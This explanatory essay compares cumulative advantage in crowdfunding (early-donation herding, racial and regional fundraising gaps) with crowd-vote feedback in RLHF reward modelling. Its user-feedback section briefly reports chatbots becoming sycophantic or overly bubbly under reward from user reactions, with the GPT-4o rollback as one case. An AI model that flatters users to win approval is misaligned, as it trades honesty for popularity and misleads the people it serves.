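# Cumulative advantage in crowdfunding as a model for popularity-weighted feedback in reward modelling

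## What does it mean to compare crowdfunding with training a reward model?

Crowdfunding means raising money from many people, usually in small sums through a website. Reward modelling is a step in training AI systems such as chatbots. People compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The model can then score answers that no person has judged, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Both practices turn the choices of a crowd into a number, which is the dollars raised in crowdfunding and the answer's score in reward modelling.

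People who study crowdfunding worry because early donations seem to attract later ones and some groups of people raise less than others. If the first effect magnifies the second, a modest disadvantage at the start of a campaign becomes a large one by the end. Crowd votes used to train a reward model might behave the same way, so that the preferences of an early or numerous group of voters come to dominate what the trained system produces. However, the analogy conflates mechanisms that are distinct when we look at how each practice works.

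### How a donation campaign runs

GoFundMe is the largest American site for personal appeals. *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns* (Kenworthy, Dong and colleagues, 2020) puts its share of the country's donation-based market above 90%. An organiser chooses a category and a goal, enters a name to be displayed publicly, adds a photo or video, and writes a short title and a story. After one more click the page can take money, but GoFundMe warns organisers that nobody knows it exists yet.

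So the organiser has to share the link. GoFundMe's *20 Sharing tips to increase donations* recommends doing so within ten hours, starting with at least three close friends or relatives before sharing more widely. GoFundMe's *Tips for receiving your first donations* explains that strangers usually don't donate to strangers. The first donations must then depend heavily on whom the organiser knows and how much those people can spare, perhaps more than on the merits of the appeal.

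A crowdfunding page shows later visitors evidence of earlier gifts. GoFundMe's *Donating as "Anonymous" on the fundraiser page* explains that donors' names appear unless they choose to hide them, and Kenworthy's team could also read the sum raised, the number of donations, and the counts of shares and likes from each page. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce article on fundraising for small businesses relays the advice that acquaintances give far more readily once they see that others have given. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and field experiments are needed to test whether early gifts cause later ones.

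A donation can also lead to another by making a campaign easier to find, even if no one looks at the total. Kenworthy and colleagues note that campaigns that are already popular, along with new and nearby ones, tend to appear earlier in the site's search results. These effects have little time to build, because most campaigns seem to receive the bulk of their donations in the first month, with a steep decline afterwards.

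Sociologists call the suspected process cumulative advantage, in which past success raises the chance of further success, apart from any effect of quality. Zhu and Lerman (2015), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, trace the idea to Robert Merton, who described in 1968 how already distinguished scientists receive more of the recognition. They also describe a standard formal version, preferential attachment, in which a newcomer to a network links to an existing member with probability proportional to the number of links that member already has. Someone with 900 followers is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as someone with 90, regardless of what either posts.

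In the Twitter data, the top 20% of users held more than 96% of all followers. This inequality is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because differences in quality or effort could also produce it, and people who posted more did attract more attention. Change over time is better evidence. Users who were often retweeted were more likely to gain new followers, although this is still a correlation.

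### How preferences become a model's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect records of which of two or more responses people preferred, and fit a reward model to this preference data. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

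Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Give every response a score r. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores counts. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

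Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If many people judge the same pair and a share q of them choose A, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores equals log(q/(1 − q)). This gap is 0.49 for a 62% majority and 2.2 for a 90% majority. The formula does not depend on who the voters were, when they voted, or whether they had seen one another's votes.

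The last step has a brake on it. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and a language model that chases its scores without limit drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the responses that the new model writes, ask how much more probable each one is under the new model than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. If the two models agree everywhere, the result is zero. Training then maximises

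average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives with a different letter for β. For a response y to a given prompt,

new(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In this equation, the new model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the same equation for the reward, using the ratio between the new and reference models' probabilities, which lets developers train directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

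The exponential matters for the comparison with crowdfunding because it can almost eliminate the less popular answer even if every rater judged alone. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and 62% of raters prefer the first, then with β = 1 the new model writes them in the proportion 62 to 38, matching the raters' choices. With β = 0.1 the proportion is about 134 to 1, so the answer that 38% of raters preferred almost vanishes. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

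### Two senses of "popularity-weighted"

Popularity-weighted feedback is preference data in which a response counts for more, or wins, because it got more votes from a crowd. The term covers two quite different situations.

Votes can attract further votes through herding, where people vote differently because they can see earlier votes, or through exposure bias, where an item collects more votes because more people saw it. The two are hard to separate on a real website. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly assigned upvotes on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An upvote signals approval to the person who asked the question, and it also changes the question's ranking and so what other users see. The experiment can only measure the combined effect of the approval and the change in ranking.

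In the other situation, one group supplies more of the votes. The 62% majority above could arise if seven in ten raters belong to a group in which 80% prefer the first answer, and the other three belong to a group in which 80% prefer the second. The first answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the votes. If the two groups were the same size, the vote would split evenly and the reward model would learn no gap, so the whole tilt comes from the make-up of the rater pool. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a systematic tilt in a learned reward as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback, which optimisation can amplify but does not create.

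Cumulative advantage refers only to votes attracting more votes. When a larger group outvotes a smaller one, that is ordinary majority rule, and a low β then amplifies the majority's advantage. Hiding the vote counts would stop voters from herding on them but would not change the imbalance between the groups.

Developers must also choose how to combine the votes. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, point out that most methods treat feedback from many people as if one person had given it. When several people judge the same pair, the simplest procedure is to keep only the majority's choice. A 62–38 split then enters the training data as a single win, just as a 99–1 split would, and the minority's votes are lost before the model is fitted. Their method instead weights each voter by reliability, which it estimates from how voters across the crowd agree with one another. In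 simulations, it could also identify a minority that consistently wanted something else. However, it assumes that more than half of the crowd share one idea of good behaviour.

### Three kinds of feedback, and who could lose

In crowdfunding, the person who loses is easy to identify because it is the recipient who goes without money. Donors can usually see the recipient's face and name. For a study by Kenworthy and colleagues, three people from different racial backgrounds judged recipients' race from campaign pages and agreed closely, which suggests that ordinary visitors form similar impressions. *Health inequities in medical crowdfunding*, a systematic review, covers several studies in which recipients from racial minorities raised less. A person comparing two chatbot answers sees no face, so a demographic skew would have to have some other cause, and the likely cause depends on the kind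 of feedback. Demographic skew here means a systematic difference between social groups in how well an outcome or a learned preference serves them.

Public vote scores most closely resemble a donation total. People write answers on an open website, others vote on them while seeing the current score, and developers later turn the scores into preferences. Stanford's SHP dataset, for instance, offers 385,000 such preferences from Reddit for training reward models. Writers whose style earns fewer votes may lose out. They lose no money, but if the reward model learns to score their style low, the systems trained on it will write less like them. The model may also learn nothing from a good answer posted late in a thread.

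In a blind comparison, a rater judges two responses without seeing how anyone else voted, so raters can't herd on earlier votes. Paid annotators often work this way, as do visitors to Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and choose the better answer. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 of those choices in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. Raters can still be outvoted, which hurts them and everyone who shares their taste. Bots can also vote, and Driss's team worked with another 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as automated or adversarial.

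It is harder to say where training on users' choices fits in this comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. Only about one message in a thousand received one. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and in a live test the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became bubblier, and optimising too strongly for hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

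In reward modelling, a style's lead can grow even if users never see one another's heart reactions. The newly trained model writes the next batch of messages, people react to them, and developers may train on those reactions again. A style that won the last round makes up more of what users can choose from in the next, so its lead compounds. Training a model repeatedly on its own outputs that users selected creates a curation loop, which *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically.

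The people at risk are users whom the model serves badly. Hearts at Meta clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the model for other things had little influence on that reward. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The model became so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company judged that user feedback had likely amplified the problem, but the update included several other changes, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

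### The hypothesis as three links

Cumulative advantage in crowdfunding is a good model for popularity-weighted feedback only if three things are true of the feedback, and each could be false.

1. **Unequal starts.** Some responses, styles or groups begin ahead for reasons other than quality. In crowdfunding the obvious candidate is a richer circle of friends. For votes it might be an earlier posting time, a larger share of the rater pool, or a style that the starting model already writes more often. One can check this by comparing items of similar quality at the outset.

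2. **Compounding.** The lead itself brings in more support. The cleanest test is to hand out a few extra votes or donations at random and see whether the lucky items pull further ahead than the unlucky ones. A single round of blind comparisons has no such link, however skewed the pool, unless its results somehow shape what later raters see.

3. **No later correction.** The lead lasts. If enough later choosers follow their own preference, an accidental lead shrinks, which is self-correction. Lock-in is the opposite case, where the lead persists although most people, choosing alone, would prefer something else. Telling them apart takes a long enough record, together with some measure of what people choose in isolation. The answer may also depend on what else goes into the training data: in the model that Wei and colleagues study, a large enough early lead takes over completely when training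 uses only the outputs that users picked, whereas a sufficient share of fixed outside data in every round leads to the same end state from any start.

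## Does early support in crowdfunding cause later support?

Campaigns that raise money early tend to go on raising it. Dambanemuya and Horvát (2021), in *A Multi-Platform Study of Crowd Signals Associated with Successful Online Fundraising*, examined nearly four million contributions on three sites, one each for school classrooms, personal loans and shares in start-ups. Crowd behaviour, such as when contributions arrived and how much they varied in size, predicted success better than project features did. However, a good campaign would attract money early and late even if no donor looked at what others had given. Dambanemuya and Horvát matched projects on the features that funders could see, which removes part of the problem, but two loan requests with the same credit grade can still differ in how persuasive they are or how many friends the borrower has.

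### Why records of success cannot settle the question

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) prove in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* that following people over time can't, in general, separate the two explanations. They start from the Pólya urn, a standard model of cumulative advantage. The urn begins with one black ball and one red ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random and return it together with another of the same colour. If drawing black counts as a success, then a success on the first draw raises the chance of success on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

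The same pattern can arise without feedback if each person has a fixed talent, meaning a constant chance of success p, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. Half of all first attempts succeed, and a third of people succeed on both of their first two attempts (the average of p² is 1/3). So among those who succeed once, the share who succeed again is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, as in the urn. The two processes give the same probabilities for sequences of any length, so no statistical test can tell which one produced them. The same paper shows that every model based on talent has an equivalent model based on feedback, and that the reverse also holds if the effect of talent may change over time.

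Data from Music Lab, a website for experiments on musical taste, show that a model of cumulative advantage can fit well even when people don't influence each other. In the first Music Lab experiments, published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006, participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The experimenters divided them among nine separate "worlds". In eight, people saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted an urn model to the ninth world, in which each download makes the same song more likely to get the next one. The model fitted the data very well, even though nobody in that world could have followed anyone else.

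### Handing out success at random

To test whether early support causes later support, researchers can give an early advantage to randomly chosen campaigns, since random selection doesn't systematically favour better ones. Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil did this on four websites in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). Healy quotes their main results in *Success Breeds Success Up to a Point* (2014).

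In an experiment on Kickstarter, where people fund creative projects, researchers randomly chose 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects and donated a percentage of each one's goal. Of the projects that received this donation, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects that received it averaged 2.49 later donations, not counting the researchers' own, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

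Epinions was a product-review site that paid reviewers according to how helpful users found their reviews. The team picked 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and gave a random subset a "very helpful" rating. Two weeks later, the reviews in this subset had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. The effect is smaller than on Kickstarter, perhaps because the reviews were already good and would have received positive ratings anyway.

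In an experiment on Wikipedia, researchers chose 521 of the most productive 1% of editors and gave some of them an award of the kind that editors give one another. A month later, the recipients had received noticeably more awards from other editors. Those editors may have been rewarding extra work rather than following the crowd. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* reports that, in another experiment with such awards, recipients went on to do 60% more editing than the control group. In crowdfunding, a first donation could similarly encourage an organiser to share the page more widely, in which case early success would still cause later success, but partly through the organiser's effort.

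The weakest result came from Change.org, a petition site. The team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 recent petitions. Over two weeks, the boosted petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

Van de Rijt's team then returned to Kickstarter to test whether larger gifts lead to more success. They sampled projects with goals of up to $5,000 and gave each one nothing, 1% of its goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Other donors then gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of these projects, respectively. The first gift more than doubled a project's chance of attracting another donor, while the next three added 13 percentage points, which wasn't significant. In a University College London press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Kang concluded that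 the initial boost is what matters and that such help most benefits people who start with very little.

I would be a mistake to read the missing significance as proof that the extra gifts did nothing.

The projects with four donors received 1.91 times as many later donations as those with one. This point estimate is a sizeable gain, but well below the fourfold gain that proportional feedback would produce. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) adds that the team found no difference between the groups in how many projects reached their funding goal.

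### How much of this is herding?

Early support can affect later Kickstarter funding through several channels, and petitions show one of them more clearly. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the Change.org experiment with 400 petitions written by the researchers. Each asked one of the 50 state governments for one of four taxes on the rich, using either a moral or an economic argument. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures, drawn from 60 students and staff who supported all the petitions.

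This design excludes exposure bias. Five signatures were enough to put a petition on the site's list of recent petitions, and 59 were far too few to put it on the list of popular ones, so any benefit from a higher signature count had to come from the count itself rather than from extra visitors.

Starting with more signatures helped a little. Counting only people who signed a single petition, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 as the starting number increased (p = 0.026). The highest starting number was almost 12 times the lowest, but brought only 1.7 times as many new signatures. The researchers estimated that it takes about 150 initial signatures to produce one more. When everyone was counted, the average was above four and the differences weren't significant, but much of that average came from serial signers, one of whom signed 321 of the 400 petitions.

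This is good evidence that herding on a petition's signature count is real but weak, at least among strangers. It is weaker evidence about the first donation to an empty page, because no petition in the experiment started from zero. Real sites also give popular petitions more exposure, which adds to the effect of the count itself. *How digital design shapes political participation* describes, for instance, how the British government's petition site began in March 2012 to show on its homepage the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour.

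Mock campaigns allow even tighter control. *Beyond Words* (Dambanemuya, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed crowdfunding users one project description with two lists of recent donations. Each list had four gifts totalling $400 over two days. In one list the gifts were similar in size and fairly evenly spaced, while in the other they ranged from about $10 to $270 and came at irregular intervals. Participants chose the irregular list 56.5% of the time (p = 0.0016).

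Some said the small gifts made them less embarrassed about giving little. Others thought the project with small gifts needed more help, which is the opposite of following success. When the researchers attached the lists to two competing descriptions, the preference for the irregular list fell to 52.4%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.259), and most participants credited the descriptions for their choice. These experiments show that the pattern of earlier gifts can sway people who have little other information. They can't show whether a larger total attracts more money, because the totals were equal.

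### How strong must the feedback be?

Feedback can be real without making a lead grow. Take a Pólya urn that starts with two red balls and one blue. The next ball is red with probability 2/3, which would make the red share 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which would make it 2/4. The expected red share after one draw is therefore

(2/3) × (3/4) + (1/3) × (2/4) = 2/3.

The same calculation works at every later step, so red's expected share stays at 2/3. Its lead grows from one ball out of three to an expected 100 out of 300, but stays the same as a proportion of the total. Proportional feedback therefore preserves the relative lead on average, but chance makes individual urns vary a great deal, and blue ends up with the majority in a quarter of them.

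If success attracts further success more than proportionally, the average lead widens. For example, if each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls, red's chance on the first draw is 4/5. The expected red share then rises to 70% after one draw, and in the long run nearly all the balls are one colour. If feedback is weaker than proportional, the shares drift towards equality. The Kickstarter feedback looks like this weaker kind, because projects with a fourfold head start received only 1.91 times as many later donations.

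The urn has no notion of quality, whereas people usually have some preference of their own. Van de Rijt sets out what happens when they choose in turn between an inferior option A and a better option B, after seeing what others chose. By "better" he means only that at least half of the same population would choose B if they saw no votes or equal votes. For the crowd to lock in on A, it must reach a point at which A is ahead and

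chance that the next person chooses A ≥ share of past choosers who chose A.

If the next person is less likely to choose A than past choosers were, A's share falls. The person after that sees a smaller lead and is even less likely to choose A.

In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Anyone looking only at this group would see strong herding, because most of them still choose A, but A's lead has begun to shrink. If this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is now 75%, and the next group chooses A only 45% of the time.

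A's share moves towards 15%, but this may take a long time. With groups of equal size, A keeps its overall majority until the seventh group, and more than 300 groups must choose before its share falls to 20%. A fundraiser that collects most of its money in a month could easily end before then, so a particular campaign can suffer a lasting loss even if the process corrects itself in the long run.

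### Do real crowds correct themselves?

Van de Rijt checked his condition against earlier experiments that had all found significant social influence. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people matched the length of a line after hearing others give a wrong answer. In a guessing game, people saw one ball from a hidden container and the guesses of earlier players, then guessed which of two containers the ball came from. In a wine tasting, people tried two samples of the same wine and a third that contained vinegar, and saw false ratings from earlier tasters. The table gives the share of earlier choices that favoured an option and the share of later choices that went to it.

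| Experiment | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asch, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Asch, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing game, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing game, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter, four gifts against none | 100% | 89% |
| Kickstarter, four gifts against one | 80% | 66% |
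| Epinions, four ratings against none | 100% | 54% |
| Epinions, four ratings against one | 80% | 48% |
| Identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar against wine without | 88% | 17% |

Every later share is below the earlier one, as self-correction requires. The rows that start at 100% are a weak test, because lock-in there would require every person to conform. The other rows are a better test, and in some of them the two shares are fairly close. The Kickstarter figure of 66% comes from the comparison that wasn't statistically significant, so the data are consistent with the lead disappearing entirely, and perhaps also with it shrinking only slightly.

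Van de Rijt used the longer record from Music Lab, measuring songs' quality by their downloads in the world without download counts and comparing these with downloads in the other eight worlds. When the site showed songs in random order, the average rank correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second. It would have been about 0.79 if people had chosen alone. In another version, which listed the most downloaded songs first, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for people choosing alone, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Exposure bias may therefore slow the movement of popularity toward quality, although the two versions also differed in layout.

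In a 2008 study, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. This gave the worse song in each of 20 pairs the better song's download count. The false lead shrank in every pair, but the experiment ended before the correction was complete. In one world, the later half of the participants downloaded the best song only once more than the worst, 75 times to 74.

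To follow the process to its end, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with seven choices between pairs of pictures, pieces of music or texts. He gave the less attractive option a false head start of about 110 votes to 10, then let about 3,500 people choose. The option that people preferred when choosing independently won all seven contests.

He limits his argument to cases where popularity changes only what people think of an option, and excludes those where unpopular options are harder to find. The argument therefore doesn't cover crowdfunding sites that place popular campaigns higher in their search results, so his evidence is stronger against lock-in through herding than against lock-in through exposure.

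### When an early lead does lock in

Other experiments have produced lock-in, and *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2024) explains much of the disagreement between experiments. It points out that people may respond more to which option is ahead than to how far ahead it is. The marginal majority effect, M, is the sudden jump in an option's chance of being chosen next when its share passes 50%.

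Let d be the gap in natural appeal, that is, B's chance minus A's chance when the two are level. At a tie, A's chance is (1 − d)/2. Once A edges ahead, half of the jump is added to this, and its chance becomes

(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 1/2 + (M − d)/2.

If M is greater than d, the next person is more likely than not to choose A when A is just ahead, so a bare majority for A can sustain itself. Suppose B would win 55 to 45 at a tie, so d is 0.10, and M is 0.20. With A just ahead, the next person chooses it 55% of the time. If the size of the lead doesn't affect people's choices, A's share settles around 55%, even though A is the less attractive option.

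Without such a jump, lock-in requires much stronger influence. In the paper's example, the response is a smooth S-shaped curve and d = 0.2, so A's chance at a tie is 40%. Lock-in becomes possible only when unanimous support for A would raise that chance to about 93%, and the winner then gets nearly all the support.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments. The less attractive option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 questions where M exceeded d, and for only 5 of the other 29. Van de Rijt's seven choices produced no lock-in because the pairs with a large jump also happened to differ a lot in appeal. In an experiment by Macy and colleagues, lock-in occurred for 19 of 20 political statements. Participants there learned only whether Democrats or Republicans had agreed more, so a tiny lead looked the same as a huge one. Many of the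 trials had only 100 or 220 participants, so some of these leads might have faded if the trials had been longer.

How a site presents popularity could therefore matter as much as how impressionable its visitors are. A "most popular" label, unlike an exact count, doesn't show when a lead is small. Donation pages are less clear-cut than these experiments, because a visitor can give to several campaigns or to none. Still, the large effect of the first gift on Kickstarter suggests that donors may also respond more to whether a campaign has crossed a threshold than to how far past it the campaign is.

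### Whose preference does the crowd return to?

Under Van de Rijt's definition of quality, a self-correcting crowd returns to what its own members would choose alone, which may differ from what the wider public would choose or from what is true. For the trivia questions in *The marginal majority effect*, for example, the "less appealing" answer is the one that fewer people chose without seeing any votes, even if it was correct. Self-correction therefore leads to the wrong answer on questions that most people get wrong by themselves.

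The same holds for a skewed pool of voters. In the earlier example, 62% of raters preferred the first answer, where a balanced pool would have split evenly. Suppose the first few votes happen to favour the second answer and later voters give some weight to the tally. If the crowd corrects itself, the first answer's share rises back towards 62%, not 50%, because self-correction undoes the effect of the early votes but doesn't change who votes.

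Crowdfunding has an additional difficulty, since each organiser brings a different crowd. A campaign may start slowly because the organiser's friends have little money, and there is no common pool of donors to make up for it later. Visitors to a site may also prefer some groups of recipients to others, as the gaps in money raised might suggest. If so, self-correction would restore that preference after any lucky start. A first donation from a charity or the site itself could still help, given the large effect of the first gift on Kickstarter, but it would not change later visitors' preferences.

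## Why do some groups raise less money, and does compounding widen the gap?

On GoFundMe, campaigns for Black recipients raise less money than campaigns for White recipients, mostly because the gifts are smaller. The number of gifts differs much less. This matters for compounding because an early lead would mainly help a campaign by bringing in more donors.

### How large are the racial gaps?

Kenworthy and colleagues drew their 637 campaigns at random from about 166,000 medical appeals, found by searching GoFundMe for every American zip code in 2016. The average donation was $84, and Black recipients received about $22 less per donation than comparable White recipients. This estimate is imprecise because the sample included only 52 Black recipients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from $2 to $42.

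Larger studies used software to classify race from photographs. *Can Social Movements Reduce Racial Disparities?* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2024) covered 316,767 American medical campaigns launched between January 2019 and March 2021. It counted a campaign as Black if the software found at least one Black face in its picture. These campaigns raised $3,262 on average, 15% less than the $3,835 average for the others. *Investigating Racial Disparities in Cancer Crowdfunding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the face-recognition program DeepFace to 104,809 cancer campaigns and estimated that the average gift was 17.7% higher for White than for Black fundraisers with similar goals, ages and locations.

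Zhang's team acknowledges that such software makes more mistakes with darker skin, but their results suggest a bigger problem. The reported test statistics imply that DeepFace classed about 16,000 fundraisers as American Indian or Alaska Native, a group that makes up only a few per cent of Americans. That is almost twice as many as it classed as Black. Random errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is, because they mix the groups together. But the errors may not be random, for instance if the software does worse on poor photographs in hastily made campaigns.

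For his master's thesis, *Network Replication of Inequality in Medical Crowdsourced Funding*, Igra (2020) had two online raters judge the recipient's race or ethnicity in each of 2,618 campaigns. The raters agreed 80% of the time, and Igra settled the remaining cases. His model predicts that a White man in Seattle with a goal of $15,000 would raise $9,708 and a Black man $6,389, about a third less.

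The table compares gifts to Black recipients with gifts to White recipients, except that Liu compares them with gifts to all non-Black recipients. Kenworthy, Zhang and Igra adjust their figures for other features of the campaigns.

| Study | Average gift | Number of gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy and colleagues | $22 less | 6% fewer |
| Liu and colleagues | $71 against $82 | 43.4 against 43.5 |
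| Zhang and colleagues | $73 against $86 | no clear difference between White and all other fundraisers |
| Igra | 28% smaller | 13% fewer |

Kenworthy's model assumes that the variance of the number of donations equals its mean, but the mean was 43 and the variance about 4,400. Underestimating the variance this much makes small differences look more certain than they are, so the 6% difference could be chance. Liu's near-tie in donor counts is an average over a period that includes the racial justice protests of 2020, when the number of donors to Black recipients rose. Before February 2020, Black recipients had about two fewer donors per campaign, and the gap in money raised was 20%.

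Saleh, Ajufo and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding*, found a smaller gap. Across 3,396 campaigns in Canada, the UK and the US, Black recipients raised 11.5% less. In the US alone the figure was 3.7%, which chance could easily explain. However, their model compares campaigns with the same number of donors, so it leaves out any loss from attracting fewer donors. They also sampled campaigns from GoFundMe's Discover page, where even the least successful had raised $2,772, more than twice the median in Liu's data. Sampling only successful campaigns can hide a gap, because it excludes those that a disadvantage held back the most.

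Hispanic organisers also raise less. Machado, Perez and Papanicolas (2024), in *The role of race and ethnicity in health care crowdfunding*, inferred race from organisers' names and locations in 19,711 campaigns related to organ transplants. The median campaign by a White organiser raised $3,050, compared with $2,470 for Hispanic organisers and $2,343 for Black organisers.

*Health inequities in medical crowdfunding* reviews 33 studies, but 28 of them used GoFundMe and four are the papers by Kenworthy, Saleh, Zhang and Machado, so they don't amount to 33 independent confirmations of a racial gap. The pattern also varies by group. One study in the review found that Asian men and other people of colour received more but smaller gifts than White men, and raised less overall.

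### Do women raise less than men?

The evidence on gender is mixed. In Saleh's sample, men raised 5.9% more than women. The gap was largest in Canada, and in the UK it could have been due to chance. Transgender recipients raised 27% less than women, but the sample included only 14.

Kenworthy's team found that women received about 3% fewer donations, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for the organiser's number of Facebook friends. Igra found no gender gap in money raised after adjusting for other features. Zhang's team found no clear gap in gift size, but their paper reports the share of men as 70% in the text and 30% in a table, so this result deserves little weight.

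The illness may matter more than the recipient's gender. Igra cites work by Loeb and colleagues in which breast cancer campaigns raised about $16,000 on average and prostate cancer campaigns about $1,400. But women do much more of the work of fundraising. In Kenworthy's sample, they organised about 80% of the campaigns run for someone else.

### Richer places and a few large gifts

Fundraising differs widely between places. In *Impact of Medical Conditions and Area Deprivation on Fundraising Success*, Doerstling, Engelhard and colleagues ranked American counties by a deprivation index that combines poverty, unemployment, schooling, insurance and similar measures. They split the counties into four groups, each with the same number of counties, and matched 89,645 medical campaigns to them. The least deprived group has 56.2% of the population and raised 70% of the money, while the most deprived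 group has 6.7% of the population and raised 2.5%.

The least deprived counties started about twice as many campaigns per resident as the most deprived, and each campaign raised about 1.7 times as much, so they received about 3.3 times as much per resident. More than half of the difference arises before anyone donates, because people in poor counties start fewer campaigns. Comparing only existing campaigns misses this part. It probably also misses part of the racial gap, since Black patients made up 23% of additions to transplant waiting lists in Machado's study, but Black organisers ran only 18% of the corresponding campaigns.

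Money is also concentrated in a minority of campaigns. The average campaign in Liu's data raised $3,778, three times the median of $1,265, because a few large totals pull the average up. In Igra's data, gifts of $1,000 or more made up 1.2% of donations but 19.6% of the money, and nearly half of the campaigns received at least one. Igra excluded one campaign, for a person injured at a political protest, that had 100,000 shares, more than five times as many as any other.

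Like the concentration of followers on Twitter, this is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because a wealthy relative can put a campaign far ahead without influencing any other donor.

### How much do poorer networks explain?

Most campaigns spread among friends, relatives and their acquaintances. Igra's explanation rests on the fact that sharing a campaign is free, whereas donating costs money. If Black and White recipients have equally willing friends but Black recipients' friends are poorer, both groups' campaigns should be shared equally often, but Black recipients should get fewer or smaller donations.

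The sharing results fit this well. Organisers had a median of 759 Facebook friends when the recipient was Black and 549 when the recipient was White. The median number of shares was almost the same, at 528 and 520, and Igra found no racial difference in sharing after adjusting for other features. People in poorer cities shared campaigns more, perhaps because they wanted to help but couldn't afford to give.

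Igra used donors' surnames and locations to estimate their race and check whether they resembled recipients. He estimated that more than 70% of donors to Black recipients were Black, and 77% of donors to White recipients were White. The median Black household in the US had an income of about $40,000 at the time, compared with $68,000 for the median White household. Networks that divide along racial lines will therefore differ in how much they can give, even if no donor discriminates.

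Igra couldn't observe donors' incomes, so he estimated them from the median household income in the campaign's city and how that compared with the median income of the recipient's racial group in the organiser's zip code.

Adjusting for the income estimate reduced the shortfall in the number of donations to Black recipients from 13% to about 7%, which was no longer statistically significant. For Hispanic recipients, the shortfall fell only from about 25% to 22%. Gifts to Black recipients were 28% smaller before the adjustment and 23% smaller after it, so the income estimate accounted for about a fifth of the gap in gift size.

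The amount a campaign raises is the number of gifts multiplied by their average size, so on a log scale the Black–White gap in money raised is the sum of the gaps in number and size. In Igra's models, these are 0.14 for the number of gifts and 0.32 for their size. Gift size therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gap, and estimated income explains this part poorly.

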